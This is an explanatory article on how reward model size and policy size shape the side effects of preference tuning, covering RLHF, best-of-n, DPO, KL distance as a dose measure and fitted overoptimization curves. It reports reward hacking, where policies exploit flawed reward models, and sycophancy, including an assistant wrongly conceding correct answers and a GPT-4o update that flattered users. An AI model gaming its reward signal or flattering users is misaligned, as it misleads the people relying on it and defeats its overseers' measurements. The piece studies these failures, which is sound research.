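# How reward model size and policy size affect the side effects of preference tuning

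## Preference tuning, its reward models and its side effects

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers and pick the better one, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers of chat assistants use it widely. The usual method also trains a second model, called a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score any answer, so that nobody has to read every answer the language model writes during training. Researchers call the language model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

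The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. When the policy is optimized hard enough against that score, its answers can keep scoring higher while getting worse, and traits that nobody meant to change can shift. For example, the policy may agree with its users more or give different opinions when asked. Reward models and policies range in size from a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to hundreds of billions. The question is whether the size of either model affects how soon these side effects appear and how large they grow.

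### From web text to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. One example prompt is to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old.

GPT-3 had only been pretrained to predict the next piece of text on internet pages. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave an example of a prompt to which GPT-3 might reply with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the prompt as a random web page might.

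The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model can already give the child a sensible reply, and it is the initial policy from which preference tuning starts. Supervised fine-tuning also changes a model's behaviour, which makes it harder to tell which stage produced a side effect.

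Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the Moon prompt for labelers to compare. A labeler might rank answer A, which says that people flew to the Moon and sent back pictures, above answer B, which is accurate but full of orbital mechanics. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of honest disagreement. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that the preferences come from the labelers and the researchers who instructed them, and does not guarantee that any broader group shares them.

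The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with the output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. To connect numbers with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeler prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices labelers made. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and researchers have to fix one before comparing reward models.

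Reward models often mispredict which response a person will prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from some of their labelers, the models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time.

### Three ways to apply the pressure

With a reward model in hand, Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, specifically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer to the Moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far each update can move the policy from its recent self. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy, so that training maximises

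$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL distance from the initial policy}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL distance is a measure of drift, defined below.

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The initial policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the initial policy's answers, so the procedure still counts as a new policy here. The extra computation comes at inference, when the policy generates n answers for every one shown.

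The third route removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the penalised objective above and used the fact that it has an exact solution. The best possible policy $\pi$ takes each answer's probability under the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives

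$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

for an answer y to a prompt x. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference in scores. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier tuning has made it.

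Suppose tuning has doubled the probability of the simple Moon answer and halved that of the technical one, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The simple answer's implicit lead is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points, which corresponds to a 53% chance of preferring it. The labeler preferred the simple answer, so training would widen this lead. In this method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy serves as its own reward model. In *Lecture 9* of an online course on post-training, Lambert lists recent open recipes with a DPO stage, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

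The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, the current policy keeps generating new pairs of answers and an outside judge picks the better one in each pair, so a separate reward model is needed again. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses online DPO. Its judges are generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict, A or B, instead of giving a numerical score.

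### Measuring the dose

To ask when a side effect begins, one needs a measure of how much optimisation has taken place: a dose. Training steps will do within a single PPO run, and n will do for best-of-n. The more general measure is the KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the tuned policy and the initial one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

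The KL divergence of the tuned policy from the initial policy is the average, over answers drawn from the tuned policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than it was under the initial policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if tuning has not changed the policy. At one nat, a typical answer from the tuned policy is about 2.7 times likelier than it was before tuning.

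For best-of-n there is a shortcut that needs no sampling:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 10 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.91. Sampling 100 times as many answers adds only about 4.5 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound as part of a wider family. The counterexample from Beirami and colleagues is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. The true distance for this model cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when each single answer is improbable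 and n is not too large, as is normal for a paragraph about the Moon, but it can greatly overestimate the distance for one-word answers.

KL distance has a more serious weakness as a measure of how much tuning a policy has received. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL can increase through changes unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a lot. They conclude that KL works well for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare different methods.

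### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up. To find out whether a higher proxy reward still means a better answer, an experimenter needs a separate judge that took no part in the optimisation. Using people as the judge is too expensive. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating a preference probability precisely takes many labels, that the effects are small, and that fitting a curve requires measurements at many points.

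To get around this, they used a large reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10% for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. A policy is over-optimised when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

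Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does worse on new examples, judged by the same measure it was trained on. An over-optimised policy has improved on its training measure, even on new examples, but a better score no longer means it is closer to the intended goal.

Raychev and colleagues ran a more recent version of the experiment on creative writing. Their gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as a proxy for preferences. It matches the votes on 79% of pairs held out from training. That figure is for stories written by people, and the judge's reliability on stories from a heavily tuned policy is unknown.

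The same doubt applies to any gold model. A fall in gold reward shows that the proxy has diverged from the gold model that labeled its training data, but not whether those labels were right. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people intend. If human labelers favor flattery, a gold model trained on their choices may well reward it too, and gold reward could keep rising as the flattery gets worse. Some side effects therefore need tests that don't rely on gold reward.

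### Sycophancy and changed stated views

Sycophancy means agreeing with or yielding to users because of their views rather than the evidence. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for it. In one test, they asked a factual question and then told the assistant they didn't think its answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the outset, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When they optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

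Inappropriate agreement is hard to measure because agreement is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only agreement with user claims that called for correction or qualification. They also found a weak general preference for agreement in three sets of human preference data. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of that margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

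In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

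A stated view is the opinion or self-description that a model gives when asked, with no user opinion in the prompt to agree with. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) measured such views by putting survey questions to nine models of 350 million to 178 billion parameters and comparing their answers with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Training after pretraining can change these answers a lot. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three pretrained models were near the political centre, while their assistant versions were close to the benchmark for strong Democrats. The assistant versions had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shift came from preference tuning.

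### Two sizes that do different jobs

The reward model's parameter count affects which answers earn a high score. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and any policy tuned against it will drift toward rambling. A larger reward model might learn a finer rule, but it might also learn the labelers' bad habits more exactly.

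The policy's parameter count affects which answers it writes. Before any preference tuning, a large policy may already explain the Moon landing well and so have less to gain. It may also already differ in sycophancy from a small one. It could plausibly be better at finding the unusual answers that a flawed reward model overrates, but this is an untested guess.

Separating the effects of reward model size and policy size requires experiments that change one while holding the other fixed. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Differences between those policies therefore cannot come from reward model size. Gao and colleagues varied the reward model with the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, then compared policies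 of 1.2 and 6 billion under a fixed reward model. Raychev and colleagues varied judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies from 0.6 to 8 billion, normally holding the other at 4 billion.

Some designs cannot separate the effects of policy size and reward model size. Gao and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues, in 2022 work at Anthropic, scaled the policy and the reward model together, so a trend with size in those results could come from either. In offline DPO, the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so no experiment can enlarge one without the other.

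## Moving a side-effect curve versus changing its shape

An experiment that varies one model's size and holds the other's fixed produces one curve for each size. Each curve plots an outcome, such as gold reward or the rate of sycophantic answers, against the amount of optimisation. The curves will rarely coincide, and they can differ in two main ways. A larger model's curve might rise and fall as a smaller one's does, but with a later and higher peak. Experiments on small models would then be a good guide to how large ones behave. Or the larger model might do something that the smaller one never does under any amount of optimisation, in which case experiments on small models could be badly misleading.

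### The collapse test

To make the distinction exact, write the outcome at model size $s$ and dose $d$ as

$$y_s(d) = c_s + h_s \, f(d / w_s)$$

Here $c_s$ is the starting level, and the positive factors $w_s$ and $h_s$ stretch the dose axis and the outcome axis, respectively. If a single function $f$ works for every size, then size only moves the curve, where moving includes stretching. If no choice of these constants makes the curves match, size changes their shape. That would happen if gold reward eventually fell at one size but kept rising at another, or if sycophancy grew steadily in small policies but stayed flat in large ones until some threshold dose.

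The rescaling has to use constants. If experimenters could transform the dose axis in any way, they could make any two steadily rising curves with the same endpoints match, and the test could not detect a change in shape.

Drug testing has a stricter version of the same idea. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a paper on a cancer drug, analysts fitted an S-shaped dose-response curve to each sample. They estimated a sample's potency relative to the standard only if the two curves had equivalent upper limits, ranges and slopes, so that only their horizontal positions differed. "Twice as potent" then means the same response at half the dose. If the shapes differ, no single number describes the difference between the curves. A claim like "a larger reward model delays over-optimisation by a factor of four" therefore also requires curves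 of the same shape.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a collapse test on ordinary training loss in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters, each for roughly the length that makes best use of its computing budget. They divided the compute used so far in each run by the run's total. From the training loss, they subtracted an estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove, then divided the remainder by its final value. The resulting curves overlapped almost exactly. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves varied less between model sizes than between random seeds at a single size, for up to the last half of training.

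The finding is about loss curves, so it doesn't carry over to side effects, but the same method can be used to study them. Differences between the rescaled curves should be compared with seed noise, because without several runs per size nobody can tell a failed collapse from chance variation. The offset also matters, since the collapse failed when Qiu and colleagues subtracted the wrong floor. Dividing each curve by its own final value forces all the curves to agree at that point, so only agreement elsewhere is evidence of a shared shape.

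The test can be sensitive. In the chess models, Qiu and colleagues made training data grow slightly too fast with model size by raising an exponent from 1.02 to 1.2. This barely worsened the trend in final loss but visibly separated the normalised curves.

### Four shapes, and a fifth

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) names four shapes for true reward as a function of dose. True reward can improve throughout, improve and then decline ("reward hacking"), decline and then improve ("reward grokking"), or decline from the start. If changing the reward model's size moved a policy from one of these shapes to another, that would count as changing the shape of its curve.

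They also present a theorem that best-of-n always gives one of the four shapes, because the curve has at most one turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a good answer 61% of the time at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 63% at n = 1,000. This example uses a contrived reward model, but it shows that a curve can rise again after a decline, so one observed peak doesn't determine the rest of the shape.

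### What the fitted forms assume

Most quantitative claims about reward model size and over-optimisation go back to two formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward. With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that may depend on the reward model's size, they are

$$R = d(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for best-of-n}$$

$$R = d(a - b \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

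Gold reward is defined as zero at zero dose, so both formulas leave out differences in starting level. In each, $a$ produces the early gain and $b$ produces the eventual decline.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so

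$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

Now apply the collapse test. Measure dose as a fraction of the peak dose, $x = d/d^*$, and gold reward as a fraction of the peak reward. Substituting $d = x\,d^*$ gives

$$\frac{R}{R^*} = 2x - x^2 \quad \text{for best-of-n}$$

$$\frac{R}{R^*} = x(1 - \log x) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ have dropped out, so for any reward model size, the best-of-n formula puts gold reward back at its starting level when $x = 2$, or four times the peak's KL distance. For reinforcement learning, this happens at $x = e$, about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance.

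This result follows algebraically from the published formulas, not from observations of language models. Fitting one of these formulas at each size assumes that size only moves the curve, so a change of shape could show up only as a bad fit.

Suppose $a$ stays at 1 and $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as it might with a larger reward model. This example illustrates how far a curve can move without changing shape.

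| Method | $b$ | KL distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 1 nat (n about 6) | 0.5 |
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 nats (n about 147) | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | about 7 nats | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | about 403 nats | 5.0 |

Halving $b$ moves the best-of-n peak to four times the KL distance and the reinforcement learning peak to about 55 times. The exponential makes the second peak's location extremely sensitive to small errors in $b$, so a peak that someone has extrapolated from early training deserves wide error bars. (The constants for the two methods come from separate fits, and using the same values for both is only a convenience.)

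Comparing policies at one fixed dose can make the underlying change look much larger than it is. At 4 nats of best-of-n, the policy with the smaller reward model has lost all of its gain while the one with the larger reward model is at its best, even though both are on the same normalised curve.

A fit that could detect a change of shape needs at least one more constant. Gao and colleagues tried one for reinforcement learning, $R = d(a - b\,d^{\gamma})$. Normalised in the same way, it becomes

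$$\frac{R}{R^*} = \frac{x(1 + \gamma - x^{\gamma})}{\gamma}$$

This time, the rescaling does not remove $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the best-of-n curve, and shrinking it towards zero gives the reinforcement learning curve, so the curves for the two methods differ in shape, even though the curves for different model sizes within a method cannot. Gao and colleagues preferred the simpler formula because $\gamma$ added a degree of freedom and its best-fitting values were small. Letting $\gamma$ vary with model size would directly test whether scale changes the shape.

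Distinguishing a moved curve from one that has changed shape would take good data, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and two related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-n shape plus an offset, had about the same error. Up to the peak, the two normalised curves never differ by more than about 16% of the peak's height. They separate clearly only well past the peak, where many experiments have few points or none. Data that cannot distinguish these two shapes cannot rule out a similar difference between model sizes either.

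The reinforcement learning formula is also a poor guide to when a change begins. Its slope is infinite at zero dose, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there.

More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons and its KL distance is at most $K$. The limit grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so it rises with the square root of KL until $K$ reaches roughly $\log M$, then stays flat rather than declining. Beyond that point, more KL raises the limit only if the number of comparisons also grows. A policy's true reward can still fall there, because the formula only limits the best achievable gain.

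Their experiments used reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to test how the height of the peak grows with $M$. They did not test whether the curve flattens after the peak. The square root of $\log M$ fitted well at every size. At 0.6 billion parameters it explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, so even the form of that trend is uncertain.

### Starting level, slope and interaction

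Gold reward starts at zero by definition, but a sycophancy rate doesn't, and it may start higher in a larger policy. Three quantities need separating. The starting level is the rate at zero dose. The slope is how much the rate changes per unit of dose. The interaction between size and dose is how much that slope differs between sizes. With $L$ for the logarithm of model size and $D$ for dose, the simplest version is

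$$\text{rate} = s_0 + s_1 L + t D + u L D$$

where $s_1$ captures the effect of size on the starting level and $u$ the interaction. Only $u$ bears on whether scale makes tuning's side effect worse.

The invented figures below give sycophancy rates for a small policy and for three possible larger ones.

| Policy | 0 nats | 4 nats | 8 nats | Added by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 34% | 38% | 8 points |
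| Large, no effect of tuning | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Large, same effect | 50% | 54% | 58% | 8 points |
| Large, stronger effect | 50% | 58% | 66% | 16 points |

Each large policy is more sycophantic than the small one at every dose. Someone who tested only the finished models, at 8 nats, would conclude in each case that the larger model was more sycophantic after preference tuning. For the first large policy, however, the whole difference existed before tuning. Telling these cases apart requires a measurement at zero dose.

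An interaction does not by itself mean that a curve has changed shape. In the strongest effect in the table, the small policy's line starts higher and has twice the slope, so it passes the collapse test. The flat line is a limiting case because it has no slope to rescale. If tuning made small policies more sycophantic and large ones less, no positive stretch could match the two lines, so the shape would have changed.

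### Rates near 0 and 100%

A rate cannot go above 100%, so a policy that starts with a high rate of a side effect has little room to get worse. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, so that rate could rise by only two percentage points. If large policies start near 100%, their curves will flatten even if tuning pushes them toward the side effect as strongly as it pushes small ones.

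Psychologists have met this problem in research on the truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have seen before. The effect looks largest for statements that are neither obviously true nor obviously false. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two experiments and found that repetition could be adding the same amount to every statement on an unbounded underlying scale. Converting that scale to percentages would then shrink the effect at both ends. In their illustration, a shift that raises belief in one statement from 50% to 79% would raise belief in another from 95% to only about 99%.

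Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call such interactions removable because they appear or disappear depending on the scale. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, looked at 188 statistically significant interactions between people's sex and genetic scores for various traits. For 46% of them, some power or log transformation of the trait made the interaction non-significant. Height is the clearest case. Men are taller on average, so a gene variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres in men, and the apparent sex difference vanishes on a logarithmic scale. No transformation that keeps the order of the values can remove an interaction in which the effect changes sign between groups.

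For sycophancy, it helps to repeat the analysis in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which have no ceiling. If larger policies show a weaker effect in percentage points but the same effect in log-odds, it isn't safe to conclude that larger models are more resistant to sycophancy. A reversal in the effect's direction is much stronger evidence of a real difference between model sizes.

Scoring can also create sudden jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how a score that rises smoothly with model size appears to jump when a benchmark reports only whether the score has passed a threshold. Suppose a policy always gives the likelier of two answers, and the probability of the sycophantic one rises from 49% to 51%. The recorded answer flips, although the model has barely changed. Recording the probability instead avoids this.

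Some thresholds, however, do not come from the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams during pretraining. The models did better than guessing only after pretraining loss had fallen to a certain level, and this threshold remained under continuous measures. If a threshold in a side-effect curve also remained under continuous measures, that would be good evidence that the curve had changed shape.

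### When the experiment stops too early

In the best-of-n example above, suppose the experimenter stops at n = 100, or 3.6 nats. The policy with the smaller reward model has lost about four fifths of its peak gain, while the gain with the larger reward model is still rising. The curves appear to have different shapes, but the one for the larger reward model would also decline if the experimenter sampled a few hundred answers.

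Real experiments have the same problem. Aouad and colleagues searched for each peak only up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. If a reward model's true peak lay beyond that, the recorded peak would be the end of the range. In the DPO-type experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter policy declined almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function. But under the same settings, the smaller policy also reached much higher KL distances. The larger policy may be immune to over-optimisation in this range, or it may not have reached a high enough KL distance to decline. A flat or rising curve supports only the claim that there is no peak below the largest dose tested.

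### Where the peak falls depends on how dose is counted

Training steps and KL distance are different measures of how far tuning has gone, and the relationship between them can depend on model size. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so its square root, $d$, grows roughly in proportion to steps. They also found that their 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far in KL than their 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

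Suppose two policies both peak at a KL of 16 nats, where $d$ is 4. If $d$ grows by 0.04 a step in the small policy and by 0.032 in the large one, the small policy peaks at step 100 and the large one at step 125. The larger policy therefore over-optimises later when the curves are plotted against steps, but size makes no difference when they are plotted against KL. Steps are more useful for deciding when to stop a run, and KL is more useful for judging how much a policy can change before its answers get worse.

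As long as $d$ is proportional to steps, plotting against one rather than the other changes only where the peak falls. A KL penalty breaks this proportionality. Gao and colleagues found that a strong penalty makes the KL distance level off during training but doesn't change the gold reward at any given KL distance. The curve of gold reward against KL therefore keeps its shape but ends earlier, while the curve against steps levels off and may never decline. If the penalty restrained large policies more than small ones, the curves against steps would fail the collapse test for a reason unrelated to how the policies respond to optimisation.

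Best-of-n has a similar problem with one-word answers, where the bound from Beirami and colleagues can far exceed the true KL distance. A stated view plotted against that bound can seem to level off at high doses only because the true dose has stopped rising.

KL distance may not be the right measure to plot every side effect against. *RL's Razor* (2025) examined forgetting, the loss of older skills during fine-tuning. In a small image-recognition network, forgetting plotted against KL distance fell on a single curve for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, without rescaling. Among language models, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL distance and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, and a larger KL distance did not always come with more forgetting. Gold reward plotted against KL distance also follows different curves for best-of-n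 and reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues found that the curves look much more alike when proxy reward replaces KL on the horizontal axis. Recording steps, KL distance and proxy reward at every checkpoint takes little work and lets others check whether a difference between sizes depends on the choice of axis.

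## Larger reward models and the gap between proxy and gold reward

Most of what researchers believe about reward model size comes from one set of experiments, which also produced the two fitted formulas above. Gao and colleagues built every model in these experiments from the GPT-3 series. They first trained the policy to imitate the InstructGPT demonstrations. They then used the gold model to label pairs of the policy's answers without noise, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained every proxy in the size experiment on the same number of comparisons.

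Gao and colleagues optimised the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO without a KL penalty. They scaled gold reward so that one unit was one standard deviation. They excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance and did not fit the trend. The smooth trends below therefore hold only for reward models large enough to learn from the preference data.

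The best-of-n formula held up under a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using only data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, about 10 nats, and the formula still fit. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a different formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had not chosen that formula before seeing the later data.

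### What a larger reward model changes

For best-of-n, both constants in $R = d(a - b\,d)$ change smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, where $R = d(a - b\log d)$, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ fixed across all sizes, and only $b$ fell as the reward model grew. With larger reward models, gold reward was higher and peaked later.

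A constant $a$ has a useful consequence. Take two reward models with constants $b_1 > b_2$, the first being the smaller model. At any dose, the larger one's advantage in gold reward is

$$(b_1 - b_2)\, d \log d$$

The advantage is zero at 1 nat, where $\log d = 0$. With the earlier illustrative values of 0.5 and 0.25, it is about 0.35 at 4 nats, 2.0 at 25 nats and 5.8 at 100 nats. So if the formula is right, reward model size hardly matters for a lightly tuned policy but matters a great deal for a heavily tuned one. In best-of-n, $a$ changes too, so a difference can appear from the first few samples.

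The logarithmic trend can't continue forever. If $b$ kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the formula would then predict that gold reward rises without end. The data cover reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and today's can be far larger, so extrapolating the trend to them is guesswork.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

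Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy to divide this effect into kinds, two of which matter most here.

One is regressional. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus unrelated noise $Z$. An answer with a very high proxy score probably has a high gold reward, but it probably also got lucky with the noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $c$ is

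$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 0.75, so an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy scores, on average, 1.5 points above average on the gold reward. A less noisy reward model raises the fraction. Average gold reward rises with proxy reward whatever the fraction is, so regressional error of this kind creates a gap between the two but doesn't make answers worse on average.

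The other kind, extremal error, occurs when optimisation carries the policy toward answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the rules the reward model learned may no longer hold. The reward model that learns to favour length without limit is an example. Gao and colleagues think extremal error is mainly responsible for the fall in gold reward, and they interpret the decline in $b$ as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to it. They link $a$ to regressional error, because the further $a$ lies below the slope of the proxy reward, the more of the optimisation pressure has gone into selecting noise.

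That reading of $a$ is loose because it assumes that proxy reward rises linearly with $d$, and a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores badly. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that noise with an unusual distribution could make gold reward start to fall without any extremal failure. But if the noise is independent of gold reward, best-of-n can never push average gold reward below its starting level, because at any given level of noise a better answer is still more likely to win. A fall below that level would rule out independent noise as the whole explanation.

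The smooth curves appear only when scores are averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can fall and then recover as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

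In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size and measured the share of each gain in proxy reward that gold reward did not match. Under the regressional formula above, that share should stay constant during training. In the run they describe in most detail, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so normally distributed noise cannot fully explain the gap.

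Gold reward in that run levelled off around step 370. Across all of Wang and colleagues' main runs, it fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. They credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off. The gap between proxy and gold reward can therefore grow without answers getting worse. In an ordinary run with a penalty, later training may simply not improve them.

### Size or data?

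A bigger model and more comparisons both make a better reward model, so their effects are easy to confuse. For their best-of-n experiments, Gao and colleagues trained reward models at every combination of size and amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Larger models did not need much less data than small ones to reach the threshold. This last result contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to the set-up.

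More passes over the same data barely lowered the reward model's validation loss, which is about 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was small and trained on plenty of data and the other was large and trained on less. They found only weak evidence for this, from gold scores at n = 1,000. If the guess were right, developers could compensate for a smaller reward model with more data, and could predict how well it would withstand optimisation from its validation loss alone.

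There is at least one counterexample. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in random seed. The model with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. The losses were close together, so small differences in loss evidently don't predict over-optimisation, though larger ones still might.

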